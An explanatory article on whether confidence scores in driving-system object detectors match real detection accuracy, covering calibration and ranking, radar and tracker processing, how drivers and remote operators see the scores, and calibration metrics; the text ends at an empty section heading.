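# Confidence scores in driving systems' object detection: whether they track correct detections, and how people read them

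## What does a confidence score say about a detected object?

An object detector is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of the things on and around the road. The data may come from a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) or a radar (which measures them with radio waves). Most detectors today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to hand-labelled examples. For each object it reports, the detector returns a class such as "pedestrian", a box marking the object's location, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later stages of the system use the scores to decide which reports to keep, and an engineer, a remote operator or the driver may see some form of the score on a screen.

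A confidence score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the object is there, even if it looks that way. Detections with higher scores can be correct more often although the scores don't match the actual share of correct detections, and people can misread an accurate score.

### Twelve boxes in one street

Suppose a camera looks down a street with ten road users in view: five cars, three pedestrians and two cyclists. The detector returns twelve boxes, with these (invented) scores:

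| Score | Reported class | What is in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | car | a car | true |
| 0.96 | car | a car | true |
| 0.93 | car | a car | true |
| 0.90 | pedestrian | a pedestrian | true |
| 0.84 | cyclist | a cyclist | true |
| 0.77 | car | a car | true |
| 0.71 | pedestrian | a life-size figure on a poster | false |
| 0.62 | pedestrian | a pedestrian | true |
| 0.55 | car | a reflection in a shop window | false |
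| 0.44 | cyclist | a cyclist | true |
| 0.38 | pedestrian | a litter bin | false |
| 0.33 | car | part of the fifth car | false |

To fill in the last column, people first draw boxes round the real objects by hand, and a program then matches the detector's boxes to theirs. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual conditions for camera images. A detection is true if it has the right class, its box overlaps the real object's box well enough, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Any other detection is false, including a second box on the same car. A real object without a match is a missed object.

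"Well enough" normally means an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover. If a car's real box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000. The IoU is 0.67, so the detection passes. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.43 and the detection fails. A box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of its width before the IoU drops below 0.5. This threshold is fairly generous, but the hand-drawn boxes are not exact either.

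The 0.5 IoU threshold still gives odd results for boxes close to it. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows a street image in which a detector draws boxes around two cars, with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The first counts as a true detection and the second as a false one, though most people would say the detector had found both. The fifth car in the table, with an IoU of 0.4, also falls below the threshold, and it counts against the detector twice, as a false detection and as a missed object.

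The rule is often different for three-dimensional boxes. The driving dataset nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, and *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 2 metres. If a pedestrian is half a metre wide and the predicted box is a metre too far to the left, the IoU is zero, but the pedestrian still counts as found under this limit. Whether a detection is correct therefore depends on the matching rule, and a score that tracks correct detections under one rule may not do so under another.

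### Where to cut the list

A driving system does not act on every box. It discards the detections that score below an operating threshold, and two fractions describe what is left. Precision is the share of reported detections that are true. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. For the street above, three thresholds give:

| Threshold | Reported | True | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
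|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes the litter bin and the badly placed car box, but also a cyclist. At 0.8 the poster and the reflection are gone too and every remaining detection is correct, but half of the road users are no longer on the list. Raising the threshold never increases recall. It usually increases precision, but going from 0.6 to 0.65 removes only the real pedestrian scored at 0.62, which lowers precision from 0.88 to 0.86.

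Engineers have to choose a threshold, the score below which detections are discarded, and the scores alone don't determine it. The choice depends on how they weigh false detections, which may make the car brake for a poster, against misses, which may mean that it does not brake for a person. They also have to choose a new threshold for each detector because, as Kuzucu and colleagues point out, one detector's scores can be spread quite differently from another's. Average precision, the standard measure of detector performance, doesn't help with this choice. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it is highest when the threshold is zero and every low-scoring box is kept. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a measure that penalizes false detections, misses and imprecise boxes together, and that is best at a threshold between the two extremes.

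### Right order, wrong numbers

Thresholding uses only the order of the scores. If every score in the street scene and the threshold were halved, the same boxes would be kept. The claim that confidence "correlates" with truth can therefore mean either that higher-scored boxes are more often correct, or that each score matches the probability that its box is correct.

One is ranking, which means that true detections should score above false ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defines it for classifiers (networks that name what is in a picture, without a box) as the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one. The same definition can be applied to the detections in the street. The eight true and four false detections make 32 pairs, and the true detection has the higher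 score in 29 of them, so the ranking is 91%. Two of the three failures involve the poster, which scored 0.71.

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues describe calibration in terms of precision in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. If 100 detections each score 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. If fewer are, the detector is overconfident.

Suppose engineers collect 300 detections from many streets. The object is real in 80 of the 100 detections that scored 0.95, 60 of the 100 that scored 0.85, and 40 of the 100 that scored 0.75. The scores put the three groups in the right order, because a higher score always means a better chance that the object is real. But they overstate that chance by 15, 25 and 35 percentage points respectively. Someone who takes 0.75 to mean "probably there" will be wrong about 60 of the 100 detections with that score.

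This kind of error is comparatively mild because it can be corrected. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if the scores are in the right order, some increasing function turns them into actual probabilities. Here the function would change 0.95 to 0.80, 0.85 to 0.60 and 0.75 to 0.40, but leave the ranking the same. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that no strictly increasing rescaling changes the probability that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one. A test of ranking therefore cannot show whether the scores are too high.

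Calibration is no evidence that a model's scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Galil and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95, so it is calibrated, but its scores give no hint of which predictions are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it always outputs 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Those scores are poor probabilities, but an investor could use them to discard every wrong prediction and keep every correct one. Model B's 0.6 is too low, because predictions with that score are always right. If a model scores every correct prediction above every wrong one, its top scores are always right and so cannot be too high. Among 523 real image classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that the best at ranking was not always the best calibrated, and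 in one family of networks the ranking improved with size while the calibration got worse.

Which of the two matters depends on how the score is used. A fixed threshold can still work when all the scores are too high, as long as someone has tuned it. But a car that weighs its camera against its other sensors needs accurate scores to do so safely. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose detection network has low confidence about whether there is an obstruction ahead. The car should then rely more on its other sensors for braking, but it may not do so if the network's scores are too high. A person who reads "95%" on a screen also needs the number to be accurate to decide how much to rely on the detection.

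Even a calibrated score describes a group of predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a score of 0.7. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so the score is off by 0.3 or 0.7. It can only match the fraction of correct predictions in a group, such as seven out of ten.

### Why the output need not be a probability

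The score has the form of a probability because the network's last step is a fixed formula that converts a raw number of any size into a value between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw number for each class. A common formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts a raw value z of 2 to 0.88 and a value of 4 to 0.98. The formula doesn't depend on how often the network is right, so the score can match that rate only if training produces raw numbers of the right size.

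During training, a program shows the network labelled examples and computes a penalty for each, typically −ln p, where p is the network's score for the correct label. It then adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. In principle, this should produce scores that match how often each label is correct. Suppose that 80% of the image patches with a certain blurry upright shape are pedestrians and 20% are posts, and that the network cannot tell them apart. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the network gives "pedestrian" a score of exactly 0.8. A score of 0.99 would raise the average to 0.93, because the penalty on each post would be much larger. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) state more generally, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that the usual penalties guarantee perfect calibration at their minimum, given infinite data.

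Real training sets are finite, and a large network can learn to tell every patch in them apart. It can learn that patch 5,112 is a pedestrian and patch 5,113 is a post, rather than treating both as a blurry shape that is a pedestrian four times in five. The best score for each patch is then 1 or 0. For a pedestrian patch, the penalty is 0.105 at a score of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, and it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing scores towards 1 or 0 long after the network gets every training example right. The scores are still extreme on a new street, where the network does make errors.

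Guo and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 2017, in the paper that first reported that modern classifiers are overconfident. They compared a small five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same set of photographs. The old network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average score was far above its accuracy. Late in one training run of the large network, the error on unseen pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those pictures rose, because the network was getting better at picking the class but worse at estimating the probability that it was right. Greater depth, greater width and weaker limits on the size of the network's internal numbers all went with larger gaps between score and accuracy, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

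Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Lane cites a proof that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few adjustable numbers. Not every modern network is overconfident, either. Minderer and colleagues found that several newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than the ones Guo had tested. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a still later generation was underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of these networks, classified 86.2% of familiar-looking photographs correctly, but its scores were off by an average of 9.4 percentage points because they were too low. An older network with 81.8% accuracy was off by only 3.8 points.

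All of that work is on classifiers, which, unlike detectors, don't have to find objects or draw boxes around them. Küppers and colleagues report that detectors' confidence scores are also miscalibrated, and Beemelmanns and colleagues treat overconfidence as a known fault of the neural networks that driving systems use. Because the classifier results have varied so much, it would be unwise to assume the direction or size of the error for a detector that nobody has measured.

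### The child between the parked cars

The street had three pedestrians, but the table lists only two. The third, a child standing between two parked cars, has no score, not even a low one, because a detector scores only the objects it reports.

Calibration cannot make up for missed objects. Küppers and colleagues define it against precision because a missed object has no confidence score, so nobody can calibrate against recall from the detector's output alone. A detector that reported only one car in ten, always at 0.95 confidence and correctly 95% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated while missing the other nine.

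Miller and colleagues examined two well-known camera detectors and distinguished five ways they miss objects. First, the detector may never propose a region of the image that fits the object. This is more likely in designs that filter their proposals early. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, one of the two detectors passes on 1,000 candidate regions and the other 163,206. Second, it may propose a good region but shift the box off the object while refining it. Third, it may give the object a passing score for the wrong class. Fourth, it may give the object no passing score for any class and so treat it as background. Fifth, it may have a correct box and delete it. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes per object and keep the one with the highest score, so if that box is badly placed, the detector deletes the good one because its score is lower.

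The cyclist at 0.44 is missed when the threshold is 0.5, but an engineer with access to the raw output can recover the detection by lowering the threshold. This does not work for an object that has no candidate region. Developers cannot count on knowing in advance which kind of miss to expect, because Miller and colleagues found that the causes of misses on standard benchmark photographs differed significantly from those on images that robots had collected in poor light and from odd viewpoints.

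## How does a detector's score become what a driver or operator sees?

The pedestrian's score of 0.90 in the street scene comes from raw numbers inside a neural network. Other programs combine those numbers with earlier images and data from other sensors. Usually they then discard the result and keep only a decision to draw a small grey figure on the driver's dashboard. An engineer's screen may show a score from either the detector or the program that follows objects over time, but a 0.90 from one estimates something different from a 0.90 from the other.

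### From raw numbers to a camera box

For each candidate box, some camera detectors convert the raw number of each class separately with the sigmoid, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) given earlier. Others use the softmax, which raises e to the power of every raw number and divides each result by the sum of them all. Softmax scores therefore add up to 1, and one of the classes has to be "background", for boxes with nothing in them. Suppose a box contains a woman pushing a bicycle (the raw numbers are invented):

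| Class | Raw number | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| cyclist | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| car | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| background | 0.5 | not used | 0.14 |

The sigmoid scores each class separately, so "pedestrian" and "cyclist" can both score high, while under the softmax any evidence for a cyclist lowers the pedestrian score. The comparison is slightly unfair because a network trained with one formula would produce different raw numbers from a network trained with the other.

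Most detectors report only the top class, so the softmax version would return "pedestrian, 0.61". The network gives only 0.14 to an empty box, which leaves 0.86 for a road user of some kind. The 0.86 is probably more useful than the 0.61 for deciding whether the car should brake, but the usual output omits it, so the detection looks doubtful.

Early versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, computed an "objectness" score for whether the box held any object, and separate class scores for what the object was if there was one. They multiplied the two to get the final score, so an objectness of 0.80 and a pedestrian score of 0.90 gave 0.72. This is the correct way to combine the two probabilities, but it also combines their errors. If the right values were 0.70 and 0.80, the final score should have been 0.56, so two overstatements of 10 percentage points became one of 16.

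In the first YOLO, the objectness score also predicted the box's IoU with the real object. A low score could mean that the detector had found little sign of an object, or that it had found one but predicted that the box fit poorly. Some later versions have no objectness score and go back to one number per class.

### Removing the duplicates

Non-maximum suppression is the standard way to delete surplus boxes on the same object. A program sorts the boxes of one class by score, keeps the highest-scoring box, and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, often about 0.5. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until it has kept or deleted every box.

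Suppose three boxes with scores of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.64 surround one pedestrian, and a fourth, scored 0.62, surrounds a second pedestrian standing partly behind the first. The program keeps the 0.90 box and deletes the two duplicates. If the fourth box has an IoU of 0.55 with the 0.90 box, the program deletes it too, and the system loses a pedestrian the detector had found with a passing score. An IoU limit of 0.6 would have kept the fourth box, but it would also leave some duplicates elsewhere in the image.

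A variant called Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of removing the boxes. In its simplest form, it multiplies the score by 1 minus the IoU, so the second pedestrian's 0.62 becomes 0.28. A pedestrian standing alone would have kept the 0.62, so the score depends on how crowded the pavement is as well as how much the image patch looks like a person.

Ordinary suppression keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate boxes and leaves its score unchanged. If the candidates' scores vary partly by chance, the highest tends to be too high. Developers train some newer detectors to return a single box per object, so those detectors don't need suppression.

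Most lidar detectors produce scores in much the same way, with three-dimensional boxes. Radar systems often work differently.

### What a radar does before it has an object

*DEEPREFLECS* (Ulrich, Gläser and Timm, 2020) describes the processing chain of a commercial car radar. Its authors added a small neural network to that chain at Bosch, the car-parts manufacturer. The first stages involve no learned confidence score. The radar's processor converts the echoes into a grid of distance against radial speed (how fast something moves towards or away from the radar), and each cell holds the strength of the signal at that distance and speed.

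Most cells contain only noise. The processor picks out the rest with a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) test. A common version sets a threshold by averaging the power in the cells around the one under test, skipping the nearest because a strong echo spills into them, and multiplying the average by a fixed factor. If the tested cell's power is above the threshold, the radar records a reflection. The threshold rises and falls with the local noise, which keeps the false-alarm rate constant.

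An echo counts only if it is stronger than the noise by a set factor. For 16 surrounding cells and ordinary receiver noise, that factor is 16 × (P^(−1/16) − 1), where P is the false-alarm rate the engineers want. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 cells requires a factor of 12.5 and produces about three false reflections per scan on a grid of 256 by 128 cells. A rate of one per million produces only about one false reflection in 30 scans, but it requires a factor of 21.9, and a distant pedestrian's echo may be too weak to meet it.

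The test can also fail next to a strong reflector. Suppose the noise has a power of 1, a pedestrian's echo has a power of 30, and a parked van's echo has a power of 200 in each of two of the 16 surrounding cells. The van raises the average from 1 to about 26. With the factor of 12.5, the threshold rises from 12.5 to above 320, so the test misses the pedestrian. As with the child between the parked cars, there is no low score for an engineer to look up later.

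CFAR controls how often noise is mistaken for a reflection. It does not estimate the probability that a real reflection comes from something that matters rather than from, say, a drinks can on the road.

For each reflection that passes, the processor estimates the direction by comparing the signals from several antennas. It then keeps only a short record of distance, radial speed, angle and radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar and is larger for cars than for pedestrians. The processor discards the rest of the grid. Ulrich and colleagues accept this loss because storing and sending the full grid can take orders of magnitude more memory and bandwidth, and because the grids depend so much on the particular radar that each new version might need its own training data.

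### Naming an object from a few reflections

One car may produce many reflections, so the next program, the tracker, groups them. At each cycle it predicts the current position of each object it is following, assigns the new reflections to those objects, and updates their positions. Ulrich and colleagues' network then classifies each object from the reflections assigned to it.

The network receives five numbers per reflection: two coordinates relative to the object's own position and heading, the radar cross-section, the distance, and the radial speed after subtracting the car's own motion. Because the list of reflections can be any length and in any order, the network applies the same small calculation to each reflection separately, then takes the maximum of each resulting feature over the whole list. It appends these maxima to every reflection's features and runs a further calculation,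 which can now relate each reflection to the rest and so calculate, for instance, the object's length and width. After a second round of maxima, a final layer applies the softmax to four classes: car, pedestrian, cyclist and non-obstacle, which covers things a car can drive over. The network has 1,284 adjustable numbers, very few for a neural network.

Ulrich and colleagues tested the classifier on a track by driving towards objects and braking just short of them, with crash-test dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The top class was correct for 97.6% of readings of non-obstacles and 95.8% of readings of cars, but only 83.9% for pedestrians and 71.4% for cyclists. Without the step that appends the maxima, accuracy fell to 58.9% for cyclists but rose slightly for pedestrians. These figures are for single readings, and the classifier would do better if it averaged over time. They are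 also a poor guide to performance on a busy street, because they come from track tests with dummies at less than 75 metres.

The tracker identifies objects before the network classifies them, so the score indicates only which class fits best. The softmax divides a total of 1 among the four classes for anything the tracker passes on. If the tracker has mistaken stray reflections for an object, the network may still return "pedestrian, 0.8". The "non-obstacle" class lets the network reject some objects, such as a can or a drain cover, but the tracker determines whether anything is there at all.

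### The tracker's running estimate

Many trackers keep an existence probability for each object they follow, whether the readings come from a camera, a lidar or a radar. It is an estimate that the object is real, based on all the readings so far, and the tracker updates it with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds (the probability that the object is real divided by the probability that it isn't), the rule is:

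new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading if the object is real) / (chance of this reading if it is not)

Suppose the tracker starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1. Suppose also that the sensor detects a real object 90% of the time and reports something at an empty spot 10% of the time. Each detection then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth.

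| Readings | Odds | Existence probability |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 0.50 |
| hit | 9 | 0.90 |
| hit, hit | 81 | 0.988 |
| hit, hit, hit | 729 | 0.999 |
| hit, miss | 1 | 0.50 |

This version of the tracker counts only hits and misses, so the 0.90 in this table would be the same whether the detector scored the box 0.55 or 0.98.

Some radar units pass the estimate on to the rest of the car. Continental's ARS 408, a radar common in research vehicles, sends an existence probability with each object, but only as one of seven ranges, from below 25% to above 99.9%. An object with one hit in the table and an object with two would both fall in the range from 90% to 99%, so the receiving program would get the same value for both.

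The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, so that a false detection in one image doesn't make another in the next image more likely. This is reasonable for random noise but plainly wrong for the life-size figure on the poster, because whatever caused the first false detection is still there in the second image. If a poster that has been falsely detected once is detected again 90% of the time, a second detection is as likely from a poster as from a person. The odds should then stay at 9 and the probability at 0.90, but the tracker reports 0.988. After ten images, which a camera may take in half a second, the tracker calculates odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 that the poster is a pedestrian. Radar has a similar problem with persistent ghosts, which are false objects that reflected signals create repeatedly.

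Engineers can reduce the problem by capping the probability or by giving less weight to readings taken close together in time. Both methods require an estimate of how strongly the errors depend on each other, which will vary with the kind of object and the street.

Misses pose a similar problem, because the 90% detection rate applies only to objects that the sensor can see. When a lorry passes in front of a pedestrian, the detection rate may drop to 10%, no higher than for an empty spot, so a miss is no evidence either way. A tracker that accounts for the lorry should keep the probability that the pedestrian is there at 0.90. Otherwise, it will cut the probability to 0.50 after one missed image and to 0.10 after two, even though the pedestrian is still there.

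A tracker can also use the detector's scores themselves, so that a high-scoring detection counts for more than a low-scoring one. Calibration then matters more, because errors in the scores compound across detections. In the example from the previous section, detections scored 0.95 were correct only 80% of the time. Suppose the tracker again starts from even odds and treats two such detections as independent evidence. Using the scores, it multiplies the odds by 19 twice and reaches a probability of 0.997, which leaves about a 1 in 360 chance that nothing is there. Using the correct figure of 0.80, it would multiply the odds by 4 twice and reach 0.94, which leaves a 1 in 17 chance.

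### When the camera and the radar disagree

Fusion, the combination of several sensors, can use the same arithmetic. The pedestrian with one camera hit has odds of 9. Suppose the radar detects 80% of real pedestrians at this distance and reports something at 20% of the empty spots. Without any change in the camera's score, the odds rise to 36 and the existence probability to 0.97 if the radar reports a reflection in the right place, or fall to 2.25 and 0.69 if it reports nothing.

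The assumption that errors are independent is easier to defend for a camera and a radar than for two images from one camera, because a printed figure that fools the camera won't necessarily fool the radar. But the two sensors can still fail together, since a poster of the figure may hang in a metal frame that reflects radio waves well, and heavy rain can degrade both.

Other systems feed data from all the sensors into one network, which returns a single score per object. The network can learn when to discount the camera, but an engineer who sees "pedestrian, 0.69" cannot tell from the number whether the sensors gave conflicting evidence or all gave weak evidence.

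### Keeping the picture steady

If the display followed the raw scores, an object whose score was near the display threshold would flicker on and off several times a second. Developers can prevent this by smoothing the scores. A typical filter adds 80% of the previous smoothed score to 20% of the new raw score. If an object's raw score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and stays there, the next five smoothed scores are 0.78, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.497. With ten updates a second and a threshold of 0.5, the object stays on the display for half a second after the drop, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres. Smoothing also delays the appearance of a person who steps into view.

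A system can also use two thresholds to decide when to show an object. It starts drawing the object when its existence probability exceeds, say, 0.7 and stops when the probability falls below 0.4. An object at 0.55 is then on the screen only if its probability exceeded 0.7 earlier and has not fallen below 0.4 since. Many trackers also wait for a set number of detections, such as three in five images, before they report an object.

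The thresholds for displaying an object may differ from those for braking. A car may brake for an object that it hasn't yet drawn on the screen, or draw one that its planning software ignores. So a driver who uses the screen to predict what the car will react to is relying on the two sets of thresholds to match.

### Percentages for engineers, pictures for drivers

Engineers see the most numbers, because their tools commonly label each box on the camera image with its class and score, as in "pedestrian 0.90". The score may come from the detector or the tracker, and the label often doesn't show which. Boxes that score below a set threshold aren't drawn, so the threshold also affects how good the detector looks. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector in the street scene would look flawless to anyone who didn't notice the five road users without a box.

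Production cars mostly show the outcome of the decision. Tesla's *Car Status*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, describes a display that shows the driver's car and the other cars the system has detected. Coloured lines radiate from the driver's car towards detected objects such as other motorists and guard rails. The colours show distance, from white (farthest) through yellow and orange to red (very close), although they look like a scale of certainty. A guard rail half a metre away would be red even if the system had barely detected it.

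The driver-assistance display in the Nissan Leaf has separate indicators for vehicles and lanes (Nissan, 2023). One shows whether the system has detected a vehicle ahead. The other shows lane markers in green when the system detects them, in grey when it doesn't, and in yellow when the car is leaving its lane. If the steering assistance is off, no lane markers appear. The driver can therefore tell whether the system is on but detecting no markings, or is off. A display that showed only detected markings would look the same in both cases.

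The same kind of decision can reach the driver as a sound. Tesla offers a chime that plays when the red traffic light a driver is waiting at turns green. The chime either plays or doesn't, so the driver doesn't learn what probability the system computed for "green".

Screens in Waymo's driverless taxis draw the surrounding road users for passengers, also without percentages. In all these designs, an object with an existence probability of 0.71 can look identical to one with 0.999. The display shows empty road both where an object scored just below the threshold and where the detector missed one entirely.

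### One light for the whole system

Other displays show the system's status rather than individual objects. Mercedes-Benz's *Steering Wheel Light Information* explains the lights for DRIVE PILOT, a system that drives the car in certain areas while the driver does something else. The lights are off when the system is unavailable, white when the driver can engage it, and turquoise when it is active. Yellow means the driver will have to take the wheel soon, and pulsating red means the need is urgent.

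No step in that sequence shows the driver a confidence score. Uncertain detections may contribute to a takeover request, but so may the end of the permitted area, and the driver sees the same yellow light in both cases. The light is an instruction to take over, which is arguably more useful than a probability to a driver who has been doing something else, such as reading e-mail.

International rules cover the same kind of information. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires signals for the system's status, failures, takeover requests, and the manoeuvres the car makes in an emergency or when the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, deals with the system's status and limits. Neither appears to require manufacturers to show a confidence value, either for single objects or for the whole system.

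### The green ball in openpilot

The company comma.ai sells a small windscreen device that runs openpilot, its driver-assistance software, in more than 350 car models. According to the product page, *comma four*, a "confidence ball" on the device's screen rises and turns green as openpilot's confidence in its ability to understand the scene increases. A separate arc grows as the system approaches its steering limits.

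The ball in openpilot's display is more likely to be a forecast of the driver's behaviour than a summary of how certain openpilot is about the things on the road, though "understand the scene" suggests the latter. openpilot's driving model predicts how likely the driver is to take over in the coming seconds, with separate predictions for braking, accelerating and steering, and the ball could easily be computed from these. The company's published descriptions don't settle which it is. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3* don't mention the ball, but they describe a driving model that passes encoded image features to a component that plans over time. Such a system doesn't need a list of scored boxes to drive, so there may be no object scores for the ball to summarise.

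If the ball's height is based on takeover predictions, one simple way to compute it would be to multiply the chances that each kind of takeover will not happen. With a 10% chance that the driver will brake and a 20% chance that they will take the wheel, the height would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That score would be calibrated if drivers left the system alone in 72% of moments with that score. Engineers could check this from driving logs without labelling any pedestrians.

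Takeovers and detection errors only partly overlap. A driver may take the wheel to use a different exit, or brake to keep a longer gap than openpilot does, and a good predictor of takeovers would lower the ball in both cases even though openpilot has detected everything correctly. It is more worrying if drivers tend to overlook the same cyclists as the cameras do, because they won't take over in those situations and a model trained on their takeovers will learn to predict none. The ball could then be high and green with a cyclist in the car's path.

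Unlike object scores, a takeover forecast can account for problems other than badly detected objects, such as faded lane markings, a sharp bend or an odd junction. It also predicts the event the driver has to be ready for, a takeover. But it gives one number for the whole scene, so a driver who sees the ball sink knows that something may be wrong ahead and has to work out what it is.

### Boxes and heat maps for remote operators

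Some driverless vehicles can request help from a person in a control centre, who watches video from the vehicle's cameras and advises the vehicle or, in some systems, steers it. The operator's software can draw boxes around detected objects in the video and show confidence with scores, colours or line thickness. Each box must appear with the image it belongs to. If the boxes lag the video by 0.2 seconds, the box around a car crossing at 50 km/h trails it by nearly 3 metres, which makes an accurate detection look inaccurate.

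A heat map can be made without boxes, using a network that gives every pixel a probability for each class, such as road, vehicle or person. Each pixel is coloured by how uncertain its classification is. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. If a pixel is equally likely to be road or person, its entropy is 1. At 90% road and 10% person it is 0.47, and at 99% to 1% it is 0.08.

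Heat maps can therefore mark places where the detector has reported nothing. The child between the parked cars has no box and no score, but the pixels there might still be bright if the network gives "person" and "vehicle" similar probabilities. They will be dark if it gives nearly all the probability to "vehicle". An overconfident network gives its preferred class a higher probability than it should, so its map is darker than it should be.

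## How do you test whether confidence tracks correct detections?

Engineers test a detector's scores by running it on images not used in its training and matching its boxes to hand-drawn ones, as in the street scene. Twelve boxes are far too few for this test, which needs hundreds or thousands of detections, sorted into groups with similar scores.

### Plotting score against precision

Suppose a detector returns 1,000 detections with scores above 0.5 (the numbers are invented):

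| Scores in the group | Detections | Mean score | True | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

A reliability diagram plots each of these groups as a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the precision on the vertical one. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Here the points rise from left to right, so higher scores go with higher precision, but all three lie below the diagonal, so the detector is overconfident in every group.

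Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its group's range. Lane recommends placing it at the group's mean score instead, because scores can bunch up at one end of the range. If most scores between 0.9 and 1.0 are close to 0.99 and the precision is 0.95, a point at the middle of the range lies exactly on the diagonal, even though the scores are about 4 percentage points too high.

Error bars show how far chance could have moved each point. The standard error of a precision p measured on n detections is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.035 for the lowest group and 0.015 for the highest. The gaps in the table are about three to five times their standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain them. But the formula holds only if errors are independent, and as with the tracker, they aren't independent when the same poster appears in many consecutive images.

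### One number for the gap

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues introduced, condenses the diagram into one number:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |sⱼ − pⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of detections in group j, n is the total number of detections, sⱼ is the group's mean score and pⱼ is its precision. For the table, the sum is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.105. Weighted by group size, the average gap between a group's mean score and its precision is 10.5 percentage points.

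The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so D-ECE would also be 0.105 if every score were too low by the same amount. Comparing the mean score with the precision shows the direction of the error. Across all 1,000 detections, the mean score is 0.84 and the precision is 0.735, so the scores are too high overall.

The result also depends on the number of groups. Küppers and colleagues used 20, and Kuzucu and colleagues used 10. Wide groups can hide errors, while narrow groups contain few detections and produce gaps by chance. If each group had 20 detections scored 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a D-ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 detections per group, it would be about 0.007. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) avoids groups by estimating the precision at each score from all the other detections, giving the most weight to those with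 similar scores. Someone still has to decide how quickly the weight falls as the scores get further apart.

Lane describes bootstrapping, a way to estimate how much of a result is luck. A program draws many new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the error on each. If two detectors' D-ECEs differ by less than the spread of these results, the difference is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

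### Ranking, and how confident the mistakes are

A calibrated detector can still rank its detections badly, so testers need a separate measure of ranking. They usually use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of true-false pairs in which the true detection has the higher score. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 50%. In the street scene, the AUROC is 91%. For the table's 735 true and 265 false detections, it would be 71% if each detection had exactly its group's mean score. That is much better than guessing, but the detector often gives a false detection a score as high as a true one's.

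Another simple measure is the mean confidence of the false detections. If true and false detections within a group have similar scores, the false ones in the table average (100 × 0.60 + 105 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.96) / 265 = 0.76, compared with 0.87 for the true ones. Most of this detector's mistakes have fairly high confidence scores.

Readers can easily mistake this average for a calibration error. If engineers changed the three scores to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.88, the detector would be calibrated on these data, but the average for its mistakes would still be 0.65. The average also rises with the operating threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes 205 of the 265 mistakes, but the remaining 60 have an average score of 0.96. The average is useful mainly for comparing detectors with similar precision at the same threshold.

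### Scores that also reflect the box

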